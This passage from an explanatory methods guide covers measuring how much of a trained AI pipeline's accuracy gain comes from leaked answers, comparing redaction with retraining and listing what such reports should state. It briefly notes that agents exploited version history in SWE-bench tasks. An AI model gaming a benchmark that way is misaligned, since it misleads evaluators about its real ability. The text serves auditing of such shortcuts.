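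Redacting both versions of the invented pipeline would take only 140 solver reruns on a test of 200 questions, plus the hand-labelling. Retraining takes far more compute. Cao and colleagues' three penalised decomposer runs took about 14 hours on one A100, an Nvidia AI processor. All their reported experiments together took about 120 hours, and preliminary and failed runs roughly doubled that.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) points out that changing features in one fixed order takes much less computation than calculating Shapley values. With five features, the fixed order needs four mixed scores instead of 30, in addition to the scores before and after training.

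Redacting both versions is the best first step in most audits where the evaluator can rerun the pipeline. It takes few resources, its main errors are measurable, and it does not depend on an order of replacement. Retraining is worth the extra resources when the decision is whether to train the system differently.

### What to state beside a shortcut share

A share should come with enough information for a reader to recalculate it:

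1. **The role and the rule for a violation.** The report should give the component's instructions, explain how it treated borderline messages, and state whether the designer fixed the rule before training.
2. **The method, its formula and the scores behind it.** For redaction, these are the scores before and after training, with and without leaks. In the invented pipeline, 0.36, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.40 let a reader calculate both the 71% and the 88%.
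3. **The leak rate that remains.** A retraining study should give the leak rate of both trained systems.
4. **The detector's errors on each version.** The report should include the number of hand-labelled messages and intervals for sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when these checks go badly, instead of looking for an estimator with a more favourable result.
5. **The treatment of leaking runs.** If the evaluator discarded them or counted them as wrong, the report should give the result both ways, as METR did.
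6. **The uncertainty and its sources.** An interval over test questions does not include variation between training runs, so the number of seeds belongs beside it. Shapley values need intervals too. For example, Liu's 95% interval for planning runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so the harm could have been very small.
7. **The messages, or at least a sample.** CAISI recommends sharing transcripts where possible, and otherwise the test configuration and the method of review. After someone discovered that agents could exploit the version history in SWE-bench tasks, outsiders could use its public logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

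Medical research has a reporting guideline for mediation analyses, AGReMA, whose long form has 25 items. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* checked published studies against several of these items. Studies commonly reported how much the exposure changed the mediator, but most did not report how much the mediator changed the outcome. The equivalent in a pipeline study would be to report the leak rate but not how much removing a leak lowers accuracy.

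A short statement for the invented pipeline with the imperfect detector could read: "Training raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.70. Redacting detected leaks in both versions removed 56% of the gain, or an estimated 71% after correcting for the detector, which finds 80% of leaks in each version."
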